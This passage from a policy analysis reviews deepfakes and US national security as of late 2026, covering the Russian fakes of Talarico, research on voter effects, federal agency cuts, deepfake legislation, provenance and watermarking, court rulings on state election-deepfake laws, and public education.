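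Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 was deliberately targeting chatbots, and nobody has published how many voters asked chatbots about Talarico. The brief did not anticipate the role of chatbots. This is understandable in the 2019 version, but ChatGPT had been public for almost five months when CRS issued the April 2023 version.

### How much effect the fakes had

Talarico won his race. After the midterms, Javaid concluded that AI-generated political ads had not swayed voters but would probably remain in use (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) extended the conclusion about voters to foreign interference.

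Experiments partly support the view that deepfakes have changed little. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed invented political scandals to 5,750 Americans. Nearly half believed the deepfake videos, but the same scandals were about as convincing when presented in text or audio. If a written lie is as convincing, a foreign government gains less from a deepfake than its realism suggests. Foreign operators have also used AI without forging video. Ahmed cites OpenAI's discovery in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets.

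The other view is that the harm is real but hard to measure. Talarico won, but the videos may still have lost him votes, since nobody can observe the same election without them. Suppose that all 1.3 million views came from different Texas voters, which is a large overestimate, and that one in a hundred switched to his opponent. The margin would have moved by 26,000 votes, or about 0.3 percentage points at the turnout of the 2022 midterms. That shift could decide a very close race, but an ordinary poll, with a margin of error of about three points, could not detect it. A Republican campaign advertisement had also used a fake of Talarico.

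Experts told CNA that some of the harm may lie in deeper divisions and lost trust rather than in votes. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports a similar worry that voters will start doubting what is real. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested this in 2020 by showing 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The fake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

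The best evidence on the liar's dividend, the gain from dismissing genuine evidence as fake, comes from Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments, they gave more than 15,000 American adults reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The response either suggested that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents. Both versions raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence.

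That held when participants read about the scandal, but the false denial was largely ineffective when they saw video of it. This is a problem for the brief because its argument concerns recordings, and politicians can already deny written reports without deepfakes. But the team ran its surveys before convincing AI video became cheap, so the video test needs to be repeated with viewers who have seen the fakes of 2026.

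Current evidence suggests that large effects on elections are unlikely, though small ones remain possible. Bode and Groome (2026) brought researchers together just before the midterms in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, and even they left open basic questions about how effective the technology is.

### Whether the government knows enough

The brief's first question for Congress is whether the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies have enough information about foreign deepfake technology and its possible uses. In 2025, the Trump administration closed or cut back the main civilian units that tracked foreign influence.

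| Agency | Unit | What happened | Reason officials gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI | Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | To free resources for more pressing work and prevent political abuse of prosecutions |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Staff working on election security and disinformation | CISA put staff on leave and paused the work in February 2025 | The agency had strayed from its mission and into policing speech |
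| State Department | Successor to the Global Engagement Center, whose legal authority lapsed in December 2024 | Rubio closed it in April 2025 | It had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans |
| ODNI | Foreign Malign Influence Center | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that other offices would absorb its core work | It duplicated other work, and the previous administration had used it to justify censorship |

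The censorship charge comes from an older dispute over federal officials urging social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit about those contacts in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the officials had broken the law. Critics of the closures replied that the units dealt with foreign governments' campaigns and that someone had to coordinate the work. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that Congress had created ODNI's center precisely to reduce duplication.

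By September 2026, US intelligence agencies had found that Russia was using AI-generated disinformation against the midterms, according to a New York Times report summarized in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). They also attributed to Russia a series of deepfakes of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

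In October, Congress received a classified assessment of influence efforts by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, described it to reporters. The assessment found no country trying to tamper with votes, according to Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, adds that the two reported better access to intelligence under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton. Both men had reason to criticize the administration, which makes their praise more credible. However, they described foreign campaigns and said little about how good foreign deepfake technology is.

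The clearer change is in what the government tells the public. In 2024, ODNI, the FBI and CISA jointly named Russia as the source of fake election videos, in one case within about a day. In 2026, CISA did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the Talarico and Brown videos. By the night before the election, Shalev had found no statement from any of the three agencies blaming Russia for the Talarico videos.

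## The choices put to Congress and what became law, 2019 to 2026

The agencies broke no obvious rule by staying publicly silent about the Talarico videos. The main federal law on foreign deepfakes requires the intelligence agencies to notify Congress, but not voters. "Deep Fakes and National Security" never mentions that law, although the law passed two months after the paper's first version appeared.

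The brief sets out, in more general terms, the cases for labeling content, relying on existing law and educating the public. In its two examples of a labeling rule, users would have to state when and where they made a recording, or mark edited content as edited. A member of Congress could combine these approaches, for instance by supporting labels while leaving fraud to existing law.

The brief then puts seven questions to Congress. They are shortened here.

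| Question | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Do the Defense Department, State Department and intelligence agencies know enough about foreign deepfakes? | Congress ordered several assessments, but the public can't judge whether they are adequate |
| How mature are DARPA's detection tools, and is more needed? | Partly answered: the program ended without public scores, and other detectors do badly on newer fakes |
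| Are federal research and coordination adequate? | Open, though Homeland Security staff warned in 2025 that the government was unprepared |
| How should Congress balance security against free speech, art and beneficial uses? | Courts are working this out one state law at a time |
| Should platforms have to label or authenticate content, and users to supply its provenance? | No general federal requirement, but California, the European Union and China have adopted rules |
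| How far should platforms and users be accountable for malicious deepfakes? | Answered for intimate images, mostly open for the rest |
| What should the government do to educate the public? | Congress ordered research that may cover this, but does not appear to have ordered a national campaign |

### Laws that ordered reports and research

Congress first legislated on deepfakes through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The act for fiscal year 2020 became law on 20 December 2019, and WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) describes its deepfake provisions. The most important is section 5709, now in the U.S. Code as *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*.

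Section 5709 gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report on how foreign governments use or could use deepfakes. The report had to assess Chinese and Russian capabilities and list the government bodies, companies and universities involved. It also had to cover how quickly and confidently US agencies could identify a fake. These requirements almost exactly match the brief's first question.

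The section also requires the director to notify the intelligence committees whenever there is credible evidence of a foreign deepfake campaign aimed at US elections or domestic politics that "can be attributed" to a foreign government, organization or person. Congress repealed the annual updates to the report in December 2022 but kept the notifications. If the director attributed the Talarico videos to Russia, the director had to notify the committees. The requirement does not apply while attribution is uncertain, which leaves a gap when the evidence takes longer to assemble than the election campaign lasts.

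Section 5724 also authorized up to $5 million in prizes for detection technology, according to Biometric Update's *US defense bill requires comprehensive deepfake weaponization countermeasures initiative*.

The brief does mention the study ordered by section 589F of the next year's act, but makes it sound narrower than it was. The section's text, given in the entry *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title V, Section 589F* in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, orders a study of online deception aimed at servicemembers and their families. Deepfakes are one of nine subjects, alongside predatory loans, unproven medical treatments and extremist messages. The Pentagon had 150 days, until 31 May 2021, to finish the study, but the section sets no deadline for sending the findings to Congress.

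The same act required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report every year on "digital content forgery". *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004* (2021) requires these reports to cover both domestic and foreign uses and recommend ways to warn people about suspect content. According to Edwards (2025), in *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*, DHS released a 99-page report in January 2025 whose subjects closely match those requirements. One of its case studies is a fake image of the Pentagon that briefly pushed down the stock market. Law Street Media's *Questioning U.S. Readiness for Deepfake Attacks* describes the report as a blunt warning that the government was unprepared, and says the press hardly noticed it.

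The third law in this group, the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), concerns civilian research. It directs the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content, which may include detection, watermarks and public understanding. It also directs NIST to support work on measurements and standards. Despite the title, Congress wrote into the act that GANs were unlikely to be the only way to make credible deepfakes. That was more farsighted than the brief's explanation, which still centered on GANs in 2023.

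The two agencies had a year to report jointly on whether they could work with companies on detection. It is unclear whether Congress received that report, the Pentagon study or the intelligence report required by section 5709. In 2024 NIST published an overview of ways to label, trace and detect synthetic content, but it did so in response to a 2023 executive order from President Biden rather than the 2020 act. NIST staff also evaluated detectors on AI-generated images in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (Guan, Horan and Zhang, 2025).

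None of these laws imposed requirements on platforms or their users. In December 2020, a contributor to The Hill suggested that the recommendations called for in the laws could lay the groundwork for federal regulation. The regulation that eventually passed addressed a harm that the brief barely mentions.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether they are genuine or "digital forgeries". A forgery counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused or was intended to cause harm, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

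Platforms have a separate duty to remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid written request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule broadly covers websites and apps that host users' content, and each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

Critics worry that this deadline encourages platforms to remove whatever someone complains about, because a platform risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps an image up but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The counterargument is that copies spread within hours, so a careful investigation may end too late to prevent the harm to the victim.

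The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. It had already sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. It then warned 12 "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs, that they appeared to lack the required way to request removal. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still explained how to report platforms that missed the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform by then.

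On 8 September 2026, a court sentenced James Strahler of Ohio to 15 years in prison, the first sentence for a conviction under the Take It Down Act. The length is little guide to how courts will punish violations of the act itself, because Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, as Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

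The act has a narrow connection to national security. It bans threatening to publish a sexual forgery in order to coerce or extort someone, with up to 18 months in prison if the target is an adult. That covers one version of the brief's blackmail scenario, in which someone threatens an official with a fake sex tape. However, a foreign intelligence officer who did this is unlikely to stand trial. The act does not cover the Zelensky surrender video, the call to Senator Cardin or the accusation against Talarico, because none of them involved an intimate image.

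Two further bills have made progress. The DEFIANCE Act would let people depicted in sexually explicit deepfakes sue those who made, shared or sought them, with damages of $150,000 or more. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it as of November, according to Semblen's page tracking members' positions, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. The NO FAKES Act would protect everyone's voice and likeness from unauthorized AI copies. It cleared committee on 18 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Platforms would have to take down unlicensed copies, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

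### Labels, watermarks and signed records

The brief's example of a labeling rule relies on the honesty of the person who posts the content, since a forger can enter a false time and place. A witness who enters the true ones may reveal where they live or expose themselves to a government they are filming. The brief's fifth question concerns such effects on privacy and safety.

Newer systems let the camera or software make the statement instead. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped found. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, assess it for Microsoft and are fairly frank about its weaknesses. In outline, it works like this:

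1. A camera or AI program writes a record of how it made the file. Editing programs can add their changes.
2. The software calculates a short code from the file's contents, places it in the record and signs the record with a secret key.
3. The viewer's software recalculates the code and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. If someone has altered the picture or the record without signing it again, the check fails.

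The easiest attack is to remove the signed record, for instance with a screenshot. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2024) says that missing metadata may indicate an altered file. That is a weak clue, because many genuine recordings never had a signed record, and Young and colleagues worry that people will wrongly dismiss them. Cameras that work offline are also hard to trust as signers unless they keep their keys in protected hardware, and even a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true.

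Watermarks survive copying better because they are part of the picture or sound. GAO describes one type that disappears wherever someone edits the image, so an owner can prove that a picture has been altered. A watermark on AI output should instead survive editing. An encoder adds a pattern by changing the pixels too slightly for people to see, and a detector looks for that pattern. If the detector is public, a forger can keep adjusting the picture and testing it until the pattern is gone. Someone running a free generator on their own computer can often switch the watermark off.

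Young and colleagues are more worried about "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. Suppose someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photo of a war crime. The editing program correctly records the use of AI, and a platform shows an "AI" label, which gives the perpetrators an official-looking reason to call the photo fake. That would add to the liar's dividend. Showing viewers which part of the photo changed would help.

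They prefer to combine a signed record with a watermark. The watermark carries an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the record if someone has stripped the original from the file. Fingerprinting compares a file with a database of known content, but they find it too unreliable for public labels and useful mainly to investigators.

Even the combined method does more to support genuine recordings than to expose fakes, because foreign operatives can choose tools that leave no marks. It might have helped a little with Ali Bongo's New Year address in Gabon. The presidency would probably have signed the recording, but the people who called the address a deepfake already distrusted the presidency.

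Some governments now require labels anyway. China has required both visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since September 2025. The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to make synthetic output machine-detectable and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Both rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed giving existing systems longer to comply with the marking rule. California also chose August 2026 for its rule requiring large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. Young and colleagues advise lawmakers to demand only what the technology can already do reliably. That advice also suits Microsoft, which would have to comply.

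### Political deepfakes and free speech

Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) found no federal regulation of AI in political messaging as of March. Twenty-eight states had laws on AI in political advertisements, and most of these laws require disclosure rather than ban the material. Many apply only to campaigns, not to social media users who spread deepfakes.

Few of these laws have been fully tested in court, but a judge ruled against two of California's. In 2024 the state banned distributing materially deceptive election content near an election, and a separate law required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the ban that October. In August 2025 he struck down the ban under the First Amendment and found that the platform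 law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

Part of the problem was the size of the disclaimer California required on parody, which would have filled Kohls's whole screen. In January 2025, a judge in Minnesota refused to suspend a similar law there. She found that Kohls's parody was not at risk of prosecution and that a legislator who joined the suit had waited too long, so she did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

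An advertisement against Talarico shows how hard it is to draft a law that would survive. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released it by March 2026. In it, an AI-generated Talarico stands before a Texas flag and reads social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier, including one saying that radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat. He also says "So true. So true", which the committee appears to have added. The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in a corner.

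The committee argues that these were Talarico's own words. Campaigns have always quoted their opponents, sometimes with actors or ominous voices, and voters have a legitimate interest in what a candidate wrote. A ban would let officials, who often belong to one of the competing parties, decide which portrayals are misleading. The Supreme Court has also held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false, and most of this script was accurate.

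Talarico's side can fairly answer that the fake added only a false impression to the posts. A video of a man speaking to the camera suggests that he said these things, in this tone, and probably recently, none of which happened. The committee could have shown the posts on screen, so a rule against the realistic fake would not have kept any facts from voters.

That is a strong case against making the ad, but a weaker one for banning it. A disclosure law is easier to defend in court, but the committee had already disclosed the use of AI. A law could require a larger label, but that would raise the same dispute as in California. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading voters. If so, the legal case for requiring them is also weaker, since a state has to show that a restriction on speech serves its purpose.

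Texas has banned some election deepfakes since 2019, but only those published within 30 days of an election. The committee's ad appeared more than seven months before the November vote. The Russian videos accusing Talarico of assault were published within the 30 days, but Texas prosecutors probably could not reach the people who made them. The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to banning such fakes, because foreigners acting abroad have no rights under it, although Americans who repost their videos do.

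Existing law works better against fraud. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former DHS official, told a Senate committee in July that regulators had relied on existing law without a national deepfake law (Ferraro, 2026, *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*). He summed up the principle as "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI". For instance, an FTC rule has banned impersonating a business or a government agency since 2024. The principle offers little help with the Talarico ad, because quoting an opponent unfairly is legal without AI too.

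### Educating the public

Public education avoids most of the constitutional problems, but Congress has done little in this area. A white paper on foreign interference (Leis 2025) still lists media literacy among the policy options, along with disclosure rules and investment in detection. Ferraro points to Finland, which teaches children and adults to recognize AI-generated media, and recommends teaching older Americans through senior centers, doctors and places of worship.

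The value of such classes depends on what they teach. Ferraro tells people to look for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and mismatched earrings, the last of which the brief illustrated in 2019. Volunteers in the 2026 tests recognized only about half of the newer fakes, so this advice could leave people too confident about a video with no visible faults. Ferraro also suggests agreeing on a secret phrase with relatives and close colleagues, and checking unexpected requests through a known phone number. These habits don't depend on noticing a mistake, and an official called by a supposed foreign minister can use them as easily as a grandparent can.
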